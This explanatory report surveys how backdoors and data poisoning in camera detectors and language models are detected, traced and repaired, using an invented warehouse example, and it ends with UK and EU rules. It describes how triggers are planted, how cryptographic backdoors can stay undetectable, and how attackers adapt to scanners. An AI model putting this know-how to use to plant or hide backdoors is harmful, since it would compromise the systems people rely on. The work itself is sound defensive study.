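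H = −(1/N) × sum over blends and classes of [ p × ln p ]

Here p is the probability the model gives to a class. In an invented example, a door camera recognises ten employees. If a visitor's sunglasses are a trigger, the model might give the same employee a 99% probability in every blend, for an entropy of about 0.08. If it gave all ten employees equal probability in an ordinary blend, the entropy would be ln 10, or about 2.30. The defender tests clean pictures to decide how low an entropy is suspicious.

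STRIP needs neither the training data nor the model's weights, and a successful detection gives the company a picture of the trigger. It can fail if the trigger works only on certain people or if blending makes the trigger unrecognisable. It also adds computation. With ten blends per frame, a site with 50 cameras sending 25 frames a second each would have to process 12,500 extra images a second.

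Two later TrojAI methods, DUBIOUS and DBMAP, change the input in other ways and compare the model's responses with its responses to clean inputs. According to Reese and colleagues, these methods identify poisoned inputs more accurately when the defender makes assumptions about the trigger, for example that it is a colour filter rather than a small shape. A company usually doesn't know the type of trigger in advance.

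### Methods for object detectors

For a classifier, a scanner only has to find out which class a pattern produces, but for an object detector it also has to find out which object the pattern affects and where in the picture the pattern must be. Reese and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse and similar scanners took an average of 50 hours to examine one object detector, 300 times the ten-minute limit in that round of TrojAI. The problem with STRIP is that blending two street scenes changes the list of detected objects even if neither scene contains a trigger.

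Zhang and Liang (2024), in *Towards Robust Object Detection*, use a feature specific to two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN. If a backdoor affects mainly the second stage, which classifies regions, the region proposal network in the first stage may still give a high score to a person whom the second stage rejects. For each region i, the inconsistency score is:

sᵢ = | rᵢ − pᵢ |

Here rᵢ is the score from the first stage and pᵢ is the score from the second. The method ignores very small differences, averages the rest, and reports a backdoor if the average is above a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.58.

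They tested it on four detectors with a disappearance backdoor. The trigger was a white patch covering 1% of an object's bounding box, and the attacker poisoned 5% of the images. They trained clean and poisoned versions of each detector from five different starting points.

| Detector | Average score, clean | Average score, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Faster R-CNN with feature pyramid | 0.49 | 0.63 |
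| Mask R-CNN | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Double-Head R-CNN | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The threshold separates every pair, but it lies exactly halfway between the highest clean score and the lowest poisoned one, so the results don't show how well it would work on other detectors. More seriously, the algorithm needs images that already contain the trigger. A company with only ordinary footage could not run the test as described, and a company that knew about the diamond vest could simply check whether its detector misses people wearing it.

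The method can also fail if a backdoor affects both stages. If the first stage gives a hidden person a score of 0.9 and the second gives 0.1, the inconsistency is 0.8. If both give 0.1, the inconsistency is zero, even though the detector still misses the person. The method doesn't apply directly to YOLO and other one-stage detectors, which have no separate region proposal network.

ODSCAN, a scanner developed during TrojAI, does not need to know the trigger. It uses a few clean images to choose pairs of classes that an attack might affect, such as cats misclassified as dogs. It then places a pattern near an object of the first class and adjusts the pattern to change the class of the surrounding candidate boxes, starting with all the boxes and later concentrating on those that respond most. It also restricts the pattern to a polygon, because a trigger used in front of a real camera will probably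 need to be something like a patch.

Some patches fool clean detectors more than half the time, and a reconstructed trigger may succeed only 50–70% of the time even when the backdoor is real. ODSCAN therefore also uses the detector's confidence in the false boxes. On 594 models, 290 of them with backdoors, it averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 61% for six scanners adapted from image classification. It took a few hundred seconds per model.

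A scanner with 94% accuracy can still produce many false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose a company scans 1,000 downloaded detectors, of which 10 have a backdoor, and the scanner misclassifies 6% of each kind. It would flag about 9 of the models with a backdoor and 59 of the clean ones, so only about one warning in seven would be correct.

ODSCAN searches for a change from one class to another. The disappearance attacks discussed earlier make a model classify a person as background, so a firm worried about the vest would need a scanner that also searches for that change.

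*Detector Cleanse*, which Chan and colleagues proposed together with their four attacks on detectors, runs while the detector is in use. Like STRIP, it looks for unusual entropy, but in individual predicted boxes. This suits cases where a sticker has produced a false person. It is less clear how it would help when a person has disappeared, because the detector no longer predicts a box there, and the check would have to find traces of the trigger in other boxes.

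### What TrojAI found

Papers that introduced a detection method often tested it on attacks the researchers chose themselves. TrojAI, which ran its first tests in 2020, gave research teams clean and poisoned models to develop scanners on, then tested the scanners on models the teams had not seen. NIST helped run the tests and made the training data public.

The main measure was AUC, the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For eight of the rounds, the table shows the highest AUC among teams that reconstructed triggers.

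| Round | Task of the models | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Classifying images | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Judging the tone of a text | 0.95 |
| August 2022 | Detecting objects | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classifying images | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Detecting objects | 0.93 |
| February 2024 | Recognising malicious network traffic | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Generating text | 1.00 |

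These are strong results, but they came from teams that had adjusted their scanners to each round. Reese and colleagues report that scanners easily overfitted to the models supplied for training. Many still worked when the architecture or dataset changed, but were extremely sensitive to how long a model had trained, its learning rate and the trigger's properties. A method that worked for images needed a lot more work before it could handle text. Combining scanners from several teams gave better results than combining those from one team, though the advantage was less consistent on models withheld from the teams.

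Other teams looked for statistical irregularities in the weights without running the model. This is fast and worked best on smaller models, because in larger ones a backdoor changes too small a share of the weights to stand out. Many of these scanners are also trained on a reference set of clean and poisoned models, which the warehouse firm doesn't have for its own detector.

TrojAI also tested scanners on backdoors that work only some of the time, which can still be useful to an attacker who can try many times. The April 2024 round included only language models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. When researchers later tried the four best scanners on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the AUC fell from 1.00 to about chance in the worst case. In an earlier round on question answering, the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05, so less reliable backdoors are not always harder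 to find.

When the programme ended, its researchers had no dependable way to tell planted triggers from accidental weaknesses in clean models, which they call natural trojans. They had also done little testing on models with more than seven billion parameters.

### Scanning language models

Searching for a trigger is harder in text than in pictures, because a scanner can change a pixel's brightness gradually but has to replace one whole word with another. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² possible five-token triggers.

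BAIT, which won TrojAI's language-model rounds, avoids this problem by searching for the attacker's output. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a response and averages the model's predictions for what comes next over ordinary prompts. If the model has learned a fixed response, such as an advertising slogan, each word makes the next very likely. On 125 models, BAIT reached an average AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for five adapted methods.

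Microsoft researchers tried a different approach. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that poisoned language models often memorise the poisoned examples and can be made to repeat them. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 responses with different settings.
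2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in those responses.
3. It scores each piece as a possible trigger.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

For the third step, it adds up three measurements for each candidate x and averages them over several prompts:

L(x) = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-likelihood of the normal response

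A low value is suspicious. The attention term measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. This term was low in the poisoned models because they processed the trigger almost separately from the rest. Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain what to write next. The last term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal response unlikely. γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights.

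The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. It missed some backdoors because the trigger was not among the recurring pieces of text or did not rank in the top ten.

The backdoors often activated without the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger was enough about half the time. The scanner therefore only needs to find part of the trigger.

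Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their scanner with two others and found that both did worse than originally reported. BAIT detected 77% of the poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, against 83% for the new scanner. It often ranked other strings above the attacker's real output, so it needed a second language model to judge which ones were suspicious. ICLScan, which tests how easily a model learns a new backdoor from examples in its prompt, detected 42%, even though it was given the exact sentence the backdoor produced.

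The new scanner is mainly for fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's underlying idea on a backdoor that responded to a topic, obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. The test used simple sampling instead of the full scanner, but it suggests that memorised examples are a weak clue when the trigger can take many forms.

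A company needs the model's files to use the scanner, so it can check a downloaded model but usually not one available only through an online service. Microsoft's announcement, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), distinguishes this scan from an ordinary malware scan, which can find code that runs when someone opens a model file but not a behaviour that the model has learned.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, examined only the weights of two small language models, without running them, and recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Attackers who know how a detection method works can often adapt to it, and this method recovered none of 16 triggers when the attacker had done so.

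Other methods monitor what happens inside a model while it processes text. In TrojAI, simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal features distinguished triggered from ordinary inputs with an average AUC of 0.935 when the researchers chose the best layer for each backdoor. However, training the classifiers required examples with the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German when the input contains a trigger. Some internal features reliably indicated the trigger, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language, so a feature that reveals a backdoor does not necessarily cause the behaviour.

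### Why no method can find every backdoor

All these methods rely on some difference between a trigger and an ordinary feature, such as the trigger's size or its effect on the model's certainty. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature without assumptions about the attack or the data.

The contractor could claim that the diamond marked people testing the cameras. If the firm really had such a rule, its dataset could be identical to the poisoned one. An algorithm that sees only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases, so it will either miss the attack or raise a false alarm about a legitimate rule.

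Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found a related overlap inside language models. They studied a trigger that changed the output language and identified the ten attention heads (parts of a model that pass information between words) most involved in processing it. Depending on the model, three to six of these were also among the ten most involved in handling language normally. Because the backdoor partly reused existing parts of the model, a search for a separate "backdoor part" could miss it.

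Khaddaj and colleagues base their detection method on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. By this they mean the feature for which adding training examples that contain it most changes the model's answers on other examples that contain it. They train many models on random parts of the dataset, estimate how much each example affects the answers for the others, and look for a group whose members strongly support one another. This should find a backdoor that fits the assumption. If a natural feature is stronger, the method may flag that instead, and someone who knows the site has to decide whether the feature belongs there.

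*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result, but for a more powerful attacker, who trains the model and delivers it to the company. The paper's first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to the model. If the input contains a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it answers exactly as before. Even a very large test set would not reveal the backdoor, because a tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the original and altered models differ, which cryptographers consider infeasible.

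Someone who examined the inside of the model might still notice the signature check. The second construction prevents such detection in certain simpler models whose first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker instead draws numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Telling them apart from truly random numbers is as hard as a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve, so the backdoor stays hidden even from a defender who has all the weights and the training data.

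These proofs do not show that the vest backdoor is undetectable, because a contractor who can only leave out boxes can't add a signature check or choose the model's random numbers. Teaching a model such a check through poisoned examples would probably be very difficult, since the language models described earlier often failed to learn a trigger made of ten pieces of text. The proofs matter more for a base model from an unknown publisher, because a clean scan can't prove that the model has no backdoor. Reese and colleagues see the work of Goldwasser and her colleagues as a reason to develop ways to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it first.

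## What protects the training data, and what can be done after tampering?

Since a clean scan can't prove that a model has no backdoor, a company also needs to make its training data hard to alter and be able to recover if someone alters it anyway. Most protections come from ordinary computer security. They work much better against an intruder who edits stored files than against a contractor who draws false labels.

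### Records, hashes and signatures

The joint guidance from the NSA and its partners recommends recording the provenance of training data, meaning where each item came from and what happened to it before training. For a video frame from a warehouse, the record would list the camera, the time, the employee who selected the frame and the annotator who labelled it.

The guidance also recommends storing a cryptographic hash of every image and label file. Changing one pixel or moving one box produces a completely different hash, so the firm can recalculate the hashes before training to see whether any file has changed. But an intruder who can replace a file may also be able to replace its stored hash. A digital signature on the hash prevents this, because only the holder of the secret key can sign a new version.

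Signed files go into an append-only database, where each change adds a new entry and leaves the old one in place. A permanently resized or cropped copy of a frame also counts as a new entry. The NSA and its partners advise checking the database's certificate every time a training run opens the database. If the check fails, the company should stop the run and audit the whole database.

| Control | What it stops at the warehouse | What it does not stop |
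|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Frames of unknown origin entering the dataset | False labels from a known contractor |
| Hash | Unnoticed changes to a stored or copied file | Replacing a file and its hash together |
| Signature | Passing off an altered file as the approved version | False labels that the signer made or overlooked; use of a stolen key |
| Append-only database | Overwriting or deleting earlier versions | Adding a new, false version |
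| Access limits | Edits by people who have no need to make any | Misuse by people who do |

Access limits would have helped in the Beijing case, where an engineer could still log in with his old password. A valid certificate doesn't protect the labels if malicious software changes them after the check, as *(A)iSpy* describes. For data in use, the NSA and its partners recommend secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that isolate sensitive operations.

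An employee who discards night-time frames before they enter the database also gets around these controls, because those frames have no hash to check. The firm could have a program choose the frames at random and log the ones it leaves out.

The guidance advises discarding any download of external data that fails its hash check. Material crawled from the web has no trusted original to compare with, so the guidance suggests, for example, using a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. It also advises companies to consider requiring formal certification that a base model's training data contained no known compromised material, though this can cover only the poisoning that the publisher has found.

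### Labels that were false from the start

In the vest example, the contractor leaves out the friend's box and then signs the file. The hash matches, the signature is valid, and the provenance record correctly names the contractor. These checks show that the label hasn't changed since the contractor signed it, but not that it was accurate then.

Assigning frames at random takes almost no effort and limits how many labels one annotator can tamper with. If the firm divides its 18,000 frames among ten annotators, the contractor receives about 9 of the 90 vest frames and 36 of the 360 Gate 7 frames. Even if the contractor omits every box in those frames, nine-tenths of the affected figures are still boxed. By the simplified calculation used earlier, the detector then gives such figures a probability of 0.9, well above the alarm threshold of 0.5. This protection is lost if the contractor can choose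 batches or labels whole cameras at a time.

Independent double annotation checks the labels directly. A second person labels the same frame without seeing the first person's boxes, and a third person resolves any differences. Suppose the contractor made all the original labels, honest annotators miss 2.4% of people, and their mistakes are unrelated. The table shows what the third person would then have to review.

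| | All 18,000 frames labelled twice | A random 1,800 labelled twice |
|---|---|---|
| Extra labelling time at one frame a minute | 300 hours | 30 hours |
| Disagreements from ordinary mistakes | about 840 | about 84 |
| Disagreements about the vest | about 88 | about 9 |

A check of 200 frames would typically include only one missing box, and nine missing boxes around the same vest are much harder to explain away. Two people often overlook the same small or half-hidden figure, but that matters less when the person appears large in the image and wears an orange vest. The check fails if the second annotator cooperates with the contractor or copies the existing boxes.

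Whoever settles disagreements about labels and signs the finished batch should not have annotated it. The annotators then need permission only to submit labels, not to change approved ones. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) similarly asks developers to separate the environments where they develop and tune models from other systems, and to give people only the access they need.

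A further group of employees, who have no part in training, needs to collect and label the held-out test set. The contractor then can't delete the 40 test boxes at Gate 7, so that camera's score of 0 out of 40 stays visible. The UK government's code also recommends independent testers for security tests.

Even an untampered test set contains only situations that someone has filmed. In a staged test, employees walk past each camera at agreed times, so the firm knows who should appear without relying on anyone's labels. If five people walk past Gate 7 and the detector misses all five, bad luck is an implausible explanation. If misses were independent, a detector that finds 95% of people would miss all five about three times in ten million.

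A staged test finds the vest backdoor only if someone wears the vest. The firm is more likely to find it by asking people to come in their usual work clothes than by handing out identical vests, but the friend could change clothes before an announced test.

### Fifty models and a vote

Handing out frames at random limits the influence of one annotator. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) similarly limits the influence of each training example. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote on every new image. A hash of each image determines its part, so adding or removing one image doesn't move the others, and a false label affects only one model.

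The guarantee follows from counting votes. The result stays the same as long as the number of models that change sides is no larger than:

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

Here t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if to the winner. Suppose the warehouse trains 50 models on about 360 frames each, and they vote 41 to 9 that a frame shows a person. If any 15 of those 41 votes flip, the majority is still 26 to 24 for a person. If 16 flip, the vote is tied at 25 to 25 and the tie-breaking rule determines the result.

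Therefore, no set of 15 false labels can change this answer. An altered picture can affect two models, because its new hash may put it in a different part. One model then loses the original and another receives the altered version, so the guarantee covers only seven altered pictures.

The firm sees the votes only after any tampering, but the guarantee also applies to undoing it. If the vote is now 41 to 9, correcting up to 15 false labels wouldn't change the result.

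The vest attack goes beyond this limit. If 90 frames are spread at random over 50 parts, the average number of parts that receive at least one is:

50 × [ 1 − (49/50)⁹⁰ ] ≈ 42

Since 42 models could in principle change their votes, the guarantee no longer applies. The result may still stay the same, because most of those models would be trained on only one to three vest frames, which may be too few for them to learn the backdoor.

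Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much a vote protects against poisoning beyond what it guarantees. They used 1.28 million small ImageNet pictures in 1,000 classes. The trigger was a black square covering a sixteenth of the picture, and all the poisoned pictures had the same false label. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

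| Poisoned images | Single model | Vote of 16 models |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.27% | 22.51% |
| 64 | 85.22% | 56.71% |
| 128 | 95.04% | 83.50% |
| 384 | 98.27% | 97.25% |

With 16 models, the guarantee can cover at most eight poisoned images, but the vote still blocked most attacks that used 32, or about two per model. It hardly helped against attacks that used 384, or about 24 per model. The poisoned share was about the same in each part as in the whole dataset, so the protection came from the smaller number of poisoned images per model. This fits the earlier finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

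Accuracy drops because each model learns from much less data. The last column of Levine and Feizi's results gives the number of training images that could be added or removed while at least half of the test images would still be classified correctly.

| Images | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
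| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

The guarantee can be at most half the number of models, so adding models raises this limit. But if each model becomes less accurate, the models disagree more often, and the actual guarantee can shrink.

Levine and Feizi also designed a version for attackers who can change only the labels. All the models share features learned from the complete set of images without using the labels, and the method divides only the labels among the models. On CIFAR-10, 250 models reached 90.33% accuracy, and the predictions for at least half of the test images withstood 124 false labels. This version suits the vest attack better because the contractor doesn't change the pictures, although CIFAR-10 has almost three times as many training images as the warehouse.

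On the harder ImageNet task, accuracy fell from 52.53% with one model to 18.29% with 16. Wang and Feizi suggest estimating how many models a company can train by dividing the size of its dataset by the number of examples one good model needs. If a warehouse detector needs 6,000 frames to work acceptably, 18,000 frames are enough for three models. Even a unanimous vote of three tolerates only one false label. Training 16 smaller networks took less time than training the single model (2.9 hours instead of 5.3), but classifying 50,000 pictures took longer (78 seconds instead of 14).

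Both papers tested classifiers, but the firm would be using detectors. Fifty detectors would return 50 lists of boxes in slightly different positions, and the firm would have to match the boxes before counting votes. It could instead count votes on a single question, such as whether anyone is in the yard, but each detector would have trained on only about seven frames from Gate 7. Voting might also fail to stop a backdoor in the base model, because all 50 detectors would start from the same weights.

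The NSA and its partners recommend combining several models because poisoned data may affect only some of them. That is much less likely if all the models train on the same camera frames.

### A second sensor and a human check

The firm needs another source of information to notice when a detector misses someone. For example, a light barrier at a gate registers anyone who interrupts its beam, regardless of what they are wearing or what the detector has learned.

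If a barrier registered all 1,000 daily crossings in the invented yard, it would log about 54 that the detector missed, including the friend's four. A guard would need 18 minutes to watch a 20-second clip of each. After a week, about 28 of 378 clips would show the same vest. In practice, the review would take longer because passing forklifts would also trigger the barrier and add clips with nobody on foot.

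If the firm sets the alarm to sound only when both sensors respond, the vest still works, because one missed detection keeps the alarm silent. If either sensor can trigger the alarm, the barrier detects the friend, but the guards have to deal with false alarms from both systems. A second detector is a weaker check if it was trained on the same frames or started from the same base model, since it may have the same fault.

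Confirming every alarm doesn't reveal people the system missed, so guards also need to review footage from periods without alarms. They can use the barrier's log to choose which footage to check. The UK government's code recommends designing AI systems so that people can oversee them and easily assess their outputs. If a company relies on that oversight to control a risk, the code requires technical measures to make it effective.

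### Going back to a trusted version

Once the firm finds the vest clips, it should stop relying on the detector for that yard and keep copies of the model, the data and the logs as evidence. The UK government's code recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state" and requires them to prepare and test a recovery plan.

If an intruder changed files last week, the firm can use the signatures to find the last version it approved and restore it. In the vest example, even the oldest saved labels are false, so restoring them would bring the fault back. The firm has to use the provenance records to find every frame the contractor labelled, including those in the test set, and have someone else relabel them.

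The firm then retrains from the original base model instead of the poisoned detector, or from a different base model if it suspects the original.

### Tracing the responsible examples

Sometimes a company has seen one suspicious error but doesn't know which training examples caused it. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method that works backwards from the error:

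1. It estimates how the model's last layer would change if the model forgot each training example.
2. It sorts the examples into two groups with similar effects.
3. It makes a copy of the model forget one group, by training the copy to give every class the same probability on those examples while keeping its answers on the rest.
4. If the error remains at least as likely, the method clears that group and divides the remaining examples again.

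The test in the last step is:

ℓ(f(x; θ), a) ≥ ℓ(f(x; θ⁻), a)

Here x is the image that the model got wrong, a is the false answer, and θ and θ⁻ are the model's parameters before and after it forgets the group. If the loss on the false answer doesn't rise, the mistake didn't depend on that group. The method stops when it can't clear any more examples.

Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 errors for each. On average, at least 98.4% of the examples the method identified as responsible were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of all the poisoned ones. The tests included the face photographs by Wenger and colleagues, with real glasses as the trigger. Tracing one error took between two minutes and three and a half hours, depending on the dataset. An older method that estimates each example's influence separately scored below 69% on both measures for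 a simple backdoor on CIFAR-10.

The researchers also tried to hide poisoned examples from the method. In one test, they added 10,000 harmless-looking images to confuse the grouping. The share of flagged examples that were really poisoned fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, but the attack's success rate also fell, to 21%.

The method can also help separate poisoning from evasion. If forgetting either group makes the error less likely, Shan and colleagues conclude that poisoning didn't cause it. They tested this on four kinds of evasion attack and on ordinary mistakes, and the method never misidentified any of them as poisoning.

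These results don't show that the method would find the 90 vest frames. The researchers tested classifiers, and their backdoor attacks with false labels usually poisoned 10% of the data, 20 times the share poisoned at the warehouse. The method also needs the complete training data and the exact image the model got wrong, so the firm would first have to store its video and notice a missed detection, for example with the light barrier.

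Tracing an example to a person requires more care. If 98.4% of the identified examples are poisoned, about one in 60 is not. Shan and colleagues warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone designs an input so that the trace points to an innocent data supplier. They say blaming anyone requires human confirmation and reliable records of the data's origin.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models that several organisations train together. Each participant trains on its own examples and sends in only changes to the model, so the method looks for the malicious participant.

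### Repairing a model without retraining

Retraining takes time, so a company may want to repair the existing model first. Once the company knows about the vest, it could fine-tune the detector on correctly labelled frames that show the vest. Fine-tuning on ordinary clean frames is less reliable, as the tests described earlier showed.

Unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model. According to Shan and colleagues, methods that provably do this need a lot of computation, and their performance drops quickly as the number of examples grows. Their own faster method only approximates retraining, which is enough to test whether a group of examples caused an error but doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone.

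Voting models are easier to repair in one respect, because a company has to retrain only the models whose data it corrects. One false label requires retraining a single model, but 90 vest frames scattered over 50 parts of the data would require retraining about 42 of the 50 models, so the firm would save little. The firm can use a repaired detector as a stopgap while it corrects the labels and trains a replacement, provided the light barrier stays in use.

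### Legal duties in the UK and the EU

The UK government's code is voluntary. For organisations that follow it, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The warehouse firm would count as both a developer and an operator, because it trains and uses the detector.

The code requires developers to keep an audit trail of datasets and models, protect training and test data against unauthorised access, and repeat their data checks when they revise a model after user feedback. They must also document where and how they obtained public training data, because they will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all. The code recommends repeating security testing after every major update and searching the system's logs for unexpected behaviour, including signs of poisoning.

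The EU's AI Act is binding, but its Article 15 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or ready-made components such as a base model. Systems that keep learning while in use must also limit the risk that biased outputs influence their later inputs. A company that develops a high-risk system for its own use counts as the provider and must meet these requirements itself.

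The high-risk uses of camera systems include identifying people at a distance by their faces, monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour, and detecting people for border authorities. A camera system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas or electricity. Some products with their own safety laws can be high-risk too, such as medical devices that an outside body has to assess.

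An alarm that only reports someone in a private yard probably falls outside these categories. If the firm used the same footage to rate how quickly its employees work, the system would probably be high-risk.

The EU has postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as face identification and the evaluation of workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws.
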